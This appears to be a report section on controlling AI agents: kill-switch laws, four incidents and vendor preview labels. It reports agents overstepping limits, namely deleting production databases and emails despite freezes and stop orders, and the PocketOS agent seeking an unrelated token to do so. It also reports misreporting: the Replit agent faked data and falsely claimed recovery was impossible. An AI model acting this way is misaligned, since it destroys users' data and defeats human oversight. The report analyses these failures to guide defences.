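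The AI Kill Switch Act targets the companies that develop models, but a shutdown would also affect their customers. If a developer suspended a model, every agent that relied on it would lose access at once, perhaps in the middle of a batch of payments. McEachran urges organizations to plan for this. A gateway that can switch agents to another provider's model would help, though a company should first test how the replacement handles the same instructions.

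Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, sets rules for the models themselves and ranks human control above finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. A model that followed the code wouldn't search for another key after losing its access, which would make a partial halt such as Okta's more dependable. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

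## Four incidents in which permissions or stopping failed

Between July 2025 and April 2026, coding agents deleted the live databases of two businesses, Amazon's coding agent was involved in a disruption at AWS, and a general-purpose agent deleted more than 200 of a Meta researcher's emails. The researcher is the only person known to have tried to stop an agent while it was doing damage.

The accounts vary in reliability. Three of the incidents became public because the people affected posted about them on X, and most press coverage relies on those posts. The account of the AWS disruption comes largely from unnamed Amazon employees, and Amazon disputes their version.

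### Replit: a database deleted during a code freeze

Replit is an online platform where people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using it to build a web app around a database of business contacts. He blogged about the experience on 12 July, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025). The app, its database and the agent all ran on Replit, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a University of Alicante blog page that reprints an English-language news report.

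After nine days of work, Lemkin told the agent to freeze the code, meaning that nothing should change. The agent also had instructions to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" them, according to SFist (2025). It deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin found out on returning to the project, too late to stop the deletion, and announced it on 18 July.

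The freeze was an instruction to the model and not an enforcement point, because the agent could still change the live database. Fortune describes the freeze as a protective measure for production systems, which sounds like something software enforced. The reprinted report says only that Lemkin told the agent to freeze the code, which fits the outcome better.

The agent then produced made-up reports and user data, and wrongly told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. Lemkin tried the rollback against the agent's advice and got the data back, according to the software engineer Jack Vanlightly. The reprinted report credits Replit with the recovery. This may be the same event, since the rollback was Replit's feature.

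A company that believed an agent's false claim that data was gone might spend days rebuilding what it could have restored in minutes. Before accepting such a claim, it should check the vendor's documentation or ask the vendor. Before rolling back, it should also save a copy of the agent's conversation history, which investigators might need. Replit's rollback returned the whole project to an earlier checkpoint and discarded everything after it, including the conversation history.

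Replit's chief executive apologized, Tom's Hardware reported in *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. The company's fixes included separating databases and making rollback safer, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*.

Separate databases would have been the best single control. If the agent had had access only to a test copy, it could have ignored the freeze without harming the live contact records. Lemkin could not easily have added this protection, or an outside check such as an AgentCore gateway, because one vendor supplied the agent, the app and the database. A customer of such a platform can at least test a freeze before relying on it by asking the agent to change a worthless record while the freeze is on.

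### Kiro: a disruption that Amazon blames on access settings

Kiro is a coding agent from AWS. In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let it change a system that customers use, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A 13-hour interruption followed. The Financial Times reported this in February 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, and The Standard carried a summary. Amazon published a rebuttal the next day.

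According to both accounts, something went wrong in December and the permissions were too broad, but the accounts differ on how serious the problem was and what caused it.

| | The newspaper's account | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Engineers let an AI agent fix a problem without intervening | User error, in the form of a misconfigured role |
| Extent | 13 hours, affecting a system that customers use | A brief event affecting one service in one of 39 regions |
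| Permissions | AI tools had the same permissions as the person using them | The engineer's role was broader than expected |
| Approval | The engineer didn't need a second person's approval | Kiro asks for authorization by default |
| Other incidents | At least one more outage involving an AI tool | No second event affected AWS |

The service was AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, and the region was in mainland China. Amazon says no customers contacted it about the interruption and that its computing, storage and database services were unaffected. It doesn't explain how staff noticed the deletion or restored the service. Rebuilding the environment probably took up more of the 13 hours than deleting it did, so stopping Kiro partway might not have helped much.

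Accounts of the second incident are harder to reconcile. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* names the tool as Amazon Q Developer, another AWS coding assistant. The Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reports that Amazon told the newspaper this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". Amazon's later rebuttal called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the incident affected only an internal system.

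Amazon argues that a misconfigured role could cause the same trouble with any developer tool, or with no tool at all. An engineer with that role could indeed have deleted the environment by hand. But the role explains why Kiro could delete the environment, not why deletion was its solution to the problem. The Stack quotes a senior employee who told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

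It is also unclear what happened to Kiro's default request for authorization. The engineer may have turned it off or approved the deletion without understanding what it would do. The second is quite plausible, because few testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a dangerous command.

Amazon has since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems. The Stack observed that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access as well as an engineer's. If a colleague approves an engineer's access and the engineer then hands the work to an agent, nobody has reviewed what the agent does.

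A narrower role for Kiro would have been the best single control. An AWS permission boundary that excluded deleting production environments would have blocked this deletion even if both the engineer and a reviewer had approved it. If the repair required deleting the environment, the engineer could have deleted it under a different role after a colleague agreed. This would have slowed the repair, but probably by much less than 13 hours.

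### OpenClaw: stop messages that didn't stop the agent

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, was trying out OpenClaw as an email assistant. It worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. In February 2026 Yue connected it to a larger, main inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly (2026).

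Yue noticed the deletions as they happened and messaged the agent from a phone, ordering it to stop. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, describes screenshots of these messages. The deletions continued until Yue ran to the Mac mini running the agent and ended every process there, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

A "stop" message typed into a chat with an agent is more text for the model to read. The harness may hold it until the model finishes its current series of steps, or the model may read it and carry on. It isn't clear which happened here. A stop button that acted on the harness would have avoided both problems, provided Yue could reach it from a phone.

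Ending the processes worked because the agent was still issuing deletions from the Mac mini. A batch deletion already queued at the mail service could have continued. Automatic halts need testing too. According to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI reported in September 2026 that an automatic shutdown of a training run had failed to trigger and that staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

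Yue attributes the deletions to context compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When a long session fills the window, the harness replaces earlier text with a shorter version so that the agent can continue. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, Yue believes that the larger inbox triggered compaction and that the instruction to wait was lost in the process.

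Someone on X suggested a different cause, that Yue had told the agent elsewhere to be proactive. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue said this was possible, although she had searched the agent's instruction files beforehand and deleted every such line. The compaction theory fits the facts well because the fault appeared when the inbox got bigger, but nobody seems to have confirmed it by repeating the session.

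If the theory is right, testing on the small inbox could not have revealed the problem, because there wasn't enough email to fill the context window. A company that tests an agent on 50 records and then gives it 50,000 takes the same risk. The company could instead run a trial on a full-sized copy of the data, starting with an instruction that is easy to check at the end, such as a ban on touching one folder.

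Read-only access to the mailbox would have been the best single control. Yue had asked only for suggestions, and the agent could have made them without permission to delete anything. Yue would have had to delete the emails by hand or grant wider access after reading the suggestions. Compaction would not have changed the permission, because the mail service enforces it regardless of what is in the model's context.

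Revoking the agent's access to the mailbox might also have limited the damage. Many mail services let users do this from any browser, including on a phone. In a company, an administrator could have deactivated the agent's account in Entra or Okta. In either case, the agent might have kept deleting emails for a while with a token it already held.

It isn't clear how many of the emails Yue recovered, or whether OpenClaw's developers changed the software in response. Many mail services keep deleted messages for a time, and a company can check that its own does before connecting an agent.

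### PocketOS: production data deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent in the Cursor editor, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. The agent's task was routine, and it was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software where mistakes shouldn't affect customers. In the account by Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, events ran as follows:

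1. The agent found that some login details in the staging environment didn't match.
2. It chose to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. It looked for an access token that would let it do so, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
4. It sent Railway a single deletion request, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation.

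The volume contained the production database. The deletion took nine seconds, so Crane had no chance to interrupt it.

#### What the token allowed

Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services, and didn't know it could also delete storage. According to Crane, every Railway token had full permissions, whatever its purpose.

Railway disagrees. In the company's blog post on the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens that cover one workspace or one project, and says a project token can be limited to one environment. Abdelwahab concedes that the token-creation page didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required.

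Both are partly right. Narrower tokens existed, but the workspace and project tokens that Abdelwahab describes limit where a program can act, not what it can do there. A token limited to the staging environment would have protected the production database. But if Crane needed to change web addresses in production, a token limited to production might still have allowed the deletion. The fourth type of access on Railway's list has detailed permissions, but Railway designed it for outside applications that act for a user.

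#### Recovery and the missing backups

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive on X within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. PocketOS had meanwhile restored the newest backup it could find, which was three months old.

The rental companies opened on Saturday morning without records of the customers arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping them reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of PocketOS's newer customers had no account in the restored database, although the payment service was still billing them.

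Railway eventually recovered everything, according to Abdelwahab, and confirmed this to Live Science for *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Crane had blamed Railway for storing backups in the same volume as the data, citing a line in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Railway says it also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion request had only made the backups look unavailable on its website. A backup that nobody can find for 30 hours is of little use to a customer in an emergency. A company should ask its hosting provider in advance what backups exist and how long a restore takes, and should keep a copy with a different provider.

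#### The agent's confession

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. It also wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane presents this as the agent's testimony.

Live Science cautions that such a statement is text generated from training data and the conversation so far, and that agents can produce text likely to placate a user. The OpenClaw and Replit agents also apologized. The OpenClaw agent promised that it wouldn't happen again, but this gives little assurance because the promise may not stay in the agent's context window. The deletion request is much better evidence because Crane and Railway both published it, and their versions match.

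The confession does support one of Crane's conclusions, that rules written for a model can't be the only protection. Crane had put safety rules in the project's configuration and was using a model that Crane considered the best available. Cursor also advertised guardrails against commands that could destroy production systems. Crane cites an earlier case, from December 2025, in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands.

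#### Railway's changes

Before the incident, anyone who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same request from a program deleted the volume immediately and permanently. Railway then extended the 48-hour window to requests from programs, according to its *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (1 May 2026). The company also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make it clearer what each token can access.

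Crane had instead asked for a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself, such as an approval by text message or email. That would prevent the interruption as well as the permanent loss. But many companies run automated jobs that create and delete storage all day. A delay lets those jobs continue, while a confirmation step would require a person to approve each deletion.

Abdelwahab also recommends connecting agents through Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and leaves none on the developer's disk. The user chooses which projects the agent can reach. If PocketOS had used only this server, there would have been no forgotten token. But an agent can still misuse a tool that it has permission to use, so Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue".

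#### Which control would have helped most

Several controls could have prevented the deletion, but most would have required Crane to foresee it. A file rule in Claude Code or Codex can hide a token only if someone knows which file to list. A request that went straight to Railway would have bypassed an AgentCore gateway. A sandbox that blocked connections to Railway would have worked if the agent's task didn't need them.

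The 48-hour window would have been the best single control because it works whichever token an agent finds and requires no setup by the customer. Crane noticed the deletion within minutes and, with the window in place, could have reversed it before the rental companies opened on Saturday.

The window covers only the deletion of a whole volume, so an agent with the database's password could still empty the tables inside it. Someone also has to notice the deletion in time. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, so the window would have closed on Sunday, before a company that doesn't check its system on weekends would have noticed.

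## How vendors label finished and unfinished features

Vendors use release labels such as "beta" or "generally available" to show whether a feature is finished, and they label several of the controls in earlier sections as unfinished. The label affects what a customer can demand if the feature fails, changes or disappears. A company that relies on a preview feature to stop an agent may have no right to support when it needs help.

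### What the labels mean

Vendors have no common standard for labeling finished and unfinished features. Typically, a feature goes first to a small group of testers, labeled "experimental", "private preview" or "research preview". It then opens to more customers as a "beta" or "public preview". It becomes "generally available" when the vendor is ready to support it in everyday business use, though a feature may never reach that stage.

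OpenAI defines its labels for Codex unusually clearly. OpenAI's *Feature Maturity* lists four:

- **Under development:** The feature isn't ready, and customers shouldn't use it.
- **Experimental:** The feature is unstable, and OpenAI may change or remove it. Customers use it at their own risk.
- **Beta:** The feature is mostly complete and suits evaluations and pilots, but customers should expect small changes.
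- **Stable:** OpenAI fully supports the feature, keeps its behaviour consistent and considers it safe for production. It typically phases a stable feature out before removing it.

These definitions cover reliability, support and change. Uptime, data protection and liability depend on the customer's contract. A new label doesn't always mean a new feature. OpenAI's *Aligned feature stage names with public feature maturity stages* changed the stage names inside Codex to match this list and includes the note "No functional change".

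Google Cloud calls its early release stages alpha and beta. An alpha may lack features, and customers usually need an invitation to join. A beta is ready for broader testing. Each stage lasts about six months. Google doesn't guarantee uptime in either stage and normally doesn't have to provide technical support.

### The conditions attached to a preview

The AWS service terms of 11 May 2026 apply the same conditions to anything AWS labels "beta", "preview", "pre-release" or "experimental". The table compares these conditions with the general preview conditions in Google Cloud's *Cloud Identity Service Specific Terms* and in a Microsoft cloud agreement copied in Law Insider's *Preview releases Sample Clauses*.

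| | Microsoft | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Possibly none | No specific promise | None, unless the product's own terms provide it |
| Uptime | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Data | Security and privacy commitments may be weaker | Not for sensitive data, unless AWS says otherwise | Not for health records under the US law HIPAA |
| Changes | At any time, without notice | At any time | At any time, without notice |
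| Liability | No warranty | No warranty; a cap based on what the customer paid | No warranty or indemnity; a cap |

AWS caps its liability for a preview at what the customer paid for it in the 12 months before the claim. Suppose the online shop with the refund agent had used AgentCore Policy during its preview, and a fault in the policy engine let through $20,000 of wrong refunds. If the shop had paid $300 for the preview in that period, AWS's terms would limit its claim to $300, or to zero if the preview had been free.

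Customers also lose access to an AWS preview when the finished version comes out, and AWS doesn't promise to move their content across. A company that writes policy rules in a preview should therefore keep its own copy. It should also leave its customers' names out of the rules, because AWS doesn't treat the text of access rules as customer content, even in finished services, and advises against putting confidential information there.

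Microsoft's Azure terms of November 2026 set stricter conditions for its earliest previews, which it labels frontier, early access, private preview, research or experimental. Unless the product's documentation makes an exception, customers may use these features only for internal testing, not in a live environment or with personal data. Previews of generative AI features, including those open to everyone, are not intended for production either. Microsoft may store data customers submit to them, and its employees may review data flagged by an automatic abuse check. These terms cover Azure, so a company testing a preview in Intune or Entra should check the terms for that product.

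Both Microsoft's early-access terms and AWS's preview terms require confidentiality. A customer who finds that a preview's emergency halt doesn't work may not be allowed to warn others, which could help explain why independent evidence about new controls is scarce.

Google generally forbids customers to use generative AI previews commercially or in production, or to disclose their output to third parties, but Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* lists many exceptions. On Google's platform for building agents, customers may use preview models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, and any preview they pay for, in production. The exceptions lift both bans but leave Google's general preview conditions in place, so a company can legally run a live agent on one of these models, but without an uptime guarantee for the model.

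### What general availability adds

When AWS removed the beta label from EC2, its service for renting computing power, the main change was a guarantee of 99.95% availability, according to InfoQ's *Amazon's EC2 Switches from Beta to Production* (2008). That allows about four hours and twenty minutes of downtime a year. Customers could claim a credit if availability fell below the guaranteed level.

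A credit of this kind reduces the customer's bill but doesn't pay for the damage an agent did during the outage. An uptime guarantee also covers only whether a service responds, not whether it stops an agent. Entra could run all year without interruption, and a disabled agent could still keep working for an hour on an old token.

General availability can also make a control more expensive. D365 Hub's *Microsoft Agent 365 becomes generally available (GA)* reproduces a notice in which Microsoft promises "clearer licensing boundaries", production readiness and predictable support. Microsoft's June notice, *New service plans for Conditional Access and ID Protection for agents* (2026), warned some existing users of those two features that they would need a licence to keep using them. A company that had built an emergency block during the preview would have had to check its licence before relying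 on the block again.

### Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work. It can read, edit and create files in a folder the user gives it access to, for example to turn screenshots into a list of expenses. Anthropic launched it as a research preview on 12 January 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). At first, only subscribers to the Max plan, which cost $100 or $200 a month, could use it, according to *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* (Nolan, 2026).

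Anthropic said in its launch announcement, *Cowork* (2026), that it was releasing the agent early to learn what people would use it for. It warned that Cowork could delete files if instructed to and might misinterpret an instruction, and that hostile text on the internet could divert it from its task.

Anthropic opened the preview of its Cowork agent to Team and Enterprise plans on 23 January, 11 days after launching it. Cowork was on by default, so employees had access unless their company turned it off.

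#### Missing records during the preview

In late March, Cowork's activity did not appear in Anthropic's audit logs, data exports or Compliance API, which companies use to retrieve records of how employees use Claude. In *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, Anthropic told companies that needed audit trails for compliance not to enable Cowork "for regulated workloads". For example, if a bank employee changed a customer's file using Cowork, the bank could not have used Anthropic's records to show a regulator who made the change.

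Cowork saved its conversation history on each employee's computer, where administrators couldn't manage or export it centrally. Administrators could track usage, costs and tool activity through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending software activity records to monitoring tools, but Anthropic warned that this did not replace audit logging. The main switch applied to the whole organization, so a company couldn't turn Cowork on for marketing but not for legal without asking Anthropic for help.

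#### Changes at general availability

Anthropic made Cowork generally available on 9 April, according to Tech Edition's *Claude Cowork expands into shared workplace infrastructure*. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* describes the new controls. Enterprise administrators could turn Cowork on for particular groups. Administrators could also set spending limits for teams and restrict what Cowork did through each outside service, for example by letting it read records but not change them. The OpenTelemetry records now included the files Cowork had read or modified and whether a person had approved each action.

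OpenAI added monitoring and environment controls for administrators to Codex when it moved the product from research preview to general availability. Anthropic had followed a similar pattern with access controls for Cowork, but Cowork's audit gap remained. On 17 May, eva's *Anthropic's own docs say don't use Cowork for regulated workloads* (2026), an item in a legal-technology digest, reported that Anthropic's documentation still listed the missing records and advised against regulated work. In the same week, Anthropic released 12 plugins for different areas of legal practice, and eva reported that legal professionals had become Cowork's largest group of users.

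Suppose a law firm turned Cowork on after the April announcement. On 20 April, Cowork changed a figure in a lawyer's settlement spreadsheet, and in May the client asked who had changed it. Anthropic's audit logs and Compliance API would have had no record of the session. If the firm had already set up OpenTelemetry, it could have confirmed that Cowork modified the file and checked whether the lawyer approved the change. To learn what the lawyer had asked for, the firm would have needed the conversation history on the lawyer's laptop.

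#### A finished agent with an unfinished audit trail

By August, Anthropic had extended the Compliance API to Cowork, so a firm on an Enterprise plan could retrieve a transcript of each session with the prompts, responses and tool activity. Cowork was a finished product by then, but *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes the extension as a beta. The extension left out some Claude Code sessions, including those on the web and those run through Amazon Bedrock.

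By late November, Anthropic had set conditions for using Cowork with health records. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* explains that the contract US law requires for such data covers Cowork only in the desktop app, and only after the customer's primary owner applies a special configuration that makes cloud sessions unavailable. For customers with HIPAA settings, the Compliance API can retrieve sessions from employees' computers, but only from the most recent 30 days, so a hospital that discovers a mistake after six weeks would need to have saved its own copy.

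Several parts of Cowork were still in beta in November, including the Linux app and Team plan access on web and mobile. Another beta feature let a company run its security software inside the virtual machine where Cowork executes code on an employee's computer, but it didn't cover cloud sessions. A security team that approves "Cowork" should specify which parts it has approved.

### The labels on each control

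The table gives the latest label found for each control, with dates that refer to 2026 unless marked otherwise.

| Control | Label | Date and history |
|---|---|---|
| Entra Agent ID | Generally available | April; in preview in March |
| Conditional Access for agents | Generally available licence plan | Rollout planned for July to August |
| Entra ID Protection for agents | Preview, with a generally available licence plan | Autumn |
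| AgentCore Policy | Generally available | 3 March; preview from 2 December 2025 |
| Agent Governance Toolkit | Public preview | Since 2 April |
| Claude Code's server-managed settings | "Available", without a beta label | November; public beta in April |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Research preview at launch; no label in November | March; default on several plans from 14 August |
| Intune's compliance policy for AI apps | Public preview | November |
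| Intune's containment policy | Private preview | November |
| Defender's agent discovery | Generally available | 29 October |
| Defender's runtime protection | Preview | October |
| ServiceNow's kill switch | "MVP release" | September |
| CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch | Available, for the model cutoff only | 3 November |
| Okta's kill switch | Generally available | Autumn |

In March, Microsoft still offered Entra Agent ID through Frontier, an early-access programme, and warned that it might change substantially before release. Devicebase's *General Availability* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's release notes, dates the finished version to April. Conditions for customers improved with that release, but a company that had found a problem in March had no reason to assume Microsoft had fixed it.

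The entry for ID Protection looks contradictory because its two labels describe different things. Microsoft announced general availability for the licence plan in June, but its autumn documentation still called the detection feature a preview. A purchasing department could easily take the June announcement to mean that the detection feature was generally available too.

#### A preview with instructions for production

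Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor* describes the toolkit component that has the rings and the kill switch. It labels the component a public preview and warns that its programming interfaces may change. Further down, it gives a configuration "for production deployments". Both labels can be accurate, since a preview can run on a live system, but an engineer who copies the configuration may not have read the warning.

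Microsoft also lists 644 automated tests for the component, but only 16 cover the module that contains the rate limiter and the kill switch. The kill switch still depends on the company's own developers to end an agent's process. The total number of tests is therefore weak evidence that the kill switch works.

General availability may change less for the toolkit than it did for Entra Agent ID. The toolkit is free software under the MIT licence, which disclaims all warranties, and companies run it on their own machines. General availability should bring more stable interfaces, but Microsoft can't guarantee the uptime of a customer's server. A company that wants help at night would need a separate support contract or its own trained staff.

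#### Old limits and missing regions

In April, Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings (public beta)* listed two limits "during the beta period". Administrators couldn't give different groups different settings, and they couldn't distribute MCP server configurations through Anthropic's server. By November, Anthropic had removed the beta label and partly lifted the second limit, but the first remained.

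Another gap remained after the label was removed. When a developer signs in at startup on a computer with no saved rules, Claude Code waits up to five seconds for the company's rules. If they take longer, it normally opens the session anyway, so the agent can start work before the restrictions apply. Administrators can prevent this by requiring fresh rules at startup.

A generally available control may also be missing from the region a company uses. AWS's *Release notes* show AgentCore Policy reaching São Paulo and central Canada as separate launches. In June, AWS let customers add Bedrock Guardrails to Policy to filter for problems such as harmful content and exposure of sensitive information. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) lists only five regions for this feature, in Virginia, London, Stockholm, Sydney and Tokyo. A company with its gateway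 in São Paulo would have had Policy's rules without those filters.

ServiceNow's "MVP release" label is harder to interpret because it describes how much a product includes, not what support comes with it. The kill switch also requires the September release of AI Control Tower for Enterprise, so customers with older versions must upgrade before they can use it. Before signing, a customer should ask whether ServiceNow's normal support and uptime commitments apply to the kill switch.

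#### When to use an unfinished control

Waiting for every control to become generally available could leave a company with no protection for months. A preview feature is fairly safe to use as an extra check if the company would be no worse off should it fail. Defender's runtime protection is a good example if a developer's coding agent already runs in a sandbox and can't reach production systems.

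It would be much riskier to use Defender's scanning for hidden instructions as the reason to give the agent access to production. If Microsoft changed or withdrew this preview feature, the agent could keep its access without the check that had justified it. For each agent, a company should list the controls it relied on when it approved access and how the vendor labels each one. If one of them is a preview, the company should decide in advance which permission to remove if that control stops working.

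### Switching off preview features

Some vendors turn new features on by default, so leaving the settings alone can amount to accepting a trial. Anthropic's defaults for Cowork in late November differed between its two business plans:

| Feature | Team | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|
| Cowork itself | On | On |
| Cowork sessions in the cloud | On | Off |
| Built-in browser | On | On, unless the company had already turned it off |
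| "Automatically approve" mode | Allowed | Allowed, but most new tasks start with manual approval |
| Permanent approval for connector tools that change data | Off | Off |

Cowork and the built-in browser are off by default for customers with HIPAA settings. For other customers, an owner can turn Cowork off under "Organization settings", then "Cowork". The same page has a separate switch for cloud sessions, and the switches for the browser and automatic approval are under "Capabilities". An Enterprise customer can limit Cowork to a pilot group. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork Enterprise Admin Guide* warns that an employee in two groups gets the permissions of both. An administrator who removes Cowork from one group should check that its members don't still have it through another.

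Changes to Cowork's network settings apply only to new sessions, and those settings don't restrict web search, web fetching or MCP connections. An administrator who wants to keep Cowork off the internet therefore has to turn off web search and the browser features separately, review the MCP connections, and ask employees to close their current sessions. Turning Cowork off altogether is simpler, but administrators can't centrally delete the conversation histories on employees' computers.

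Many of Microsoft's preview controls don't start until an administrator acts. The clean-up policy for inactive Entra agents is off by default, and Intune's compliance policy has no effect until someone assigns it to a group. But once a company joins Frontier, its access continues until it leaves the programme. If it joined to try one product, an administrator should review who still has access to Frontier features in the Microsoft 365 admin centre.

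On AWS, a company can stop its developers from using a preview through their work accounts by leaving the actions it requires out of their permission boundary. In Codex, an administrator who lists the permitted permission profiles also excludes any that OpenAI adds later. Developers who use the Agent Governance Toolkit can pin its version in their installation files so that an automatic update doesn't introduce an untested change. They then have to install security fixes deliberately, and version 4.0.0 contained several.

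Before switching off a preview feature that protects something, an administrator should put a replacement in place or restrict the agents that depend on it. For example, if a company removes Intune's compliance policy because it locked out too many employees, laptops with forbidden agents may regain access to company data at their next check-in.
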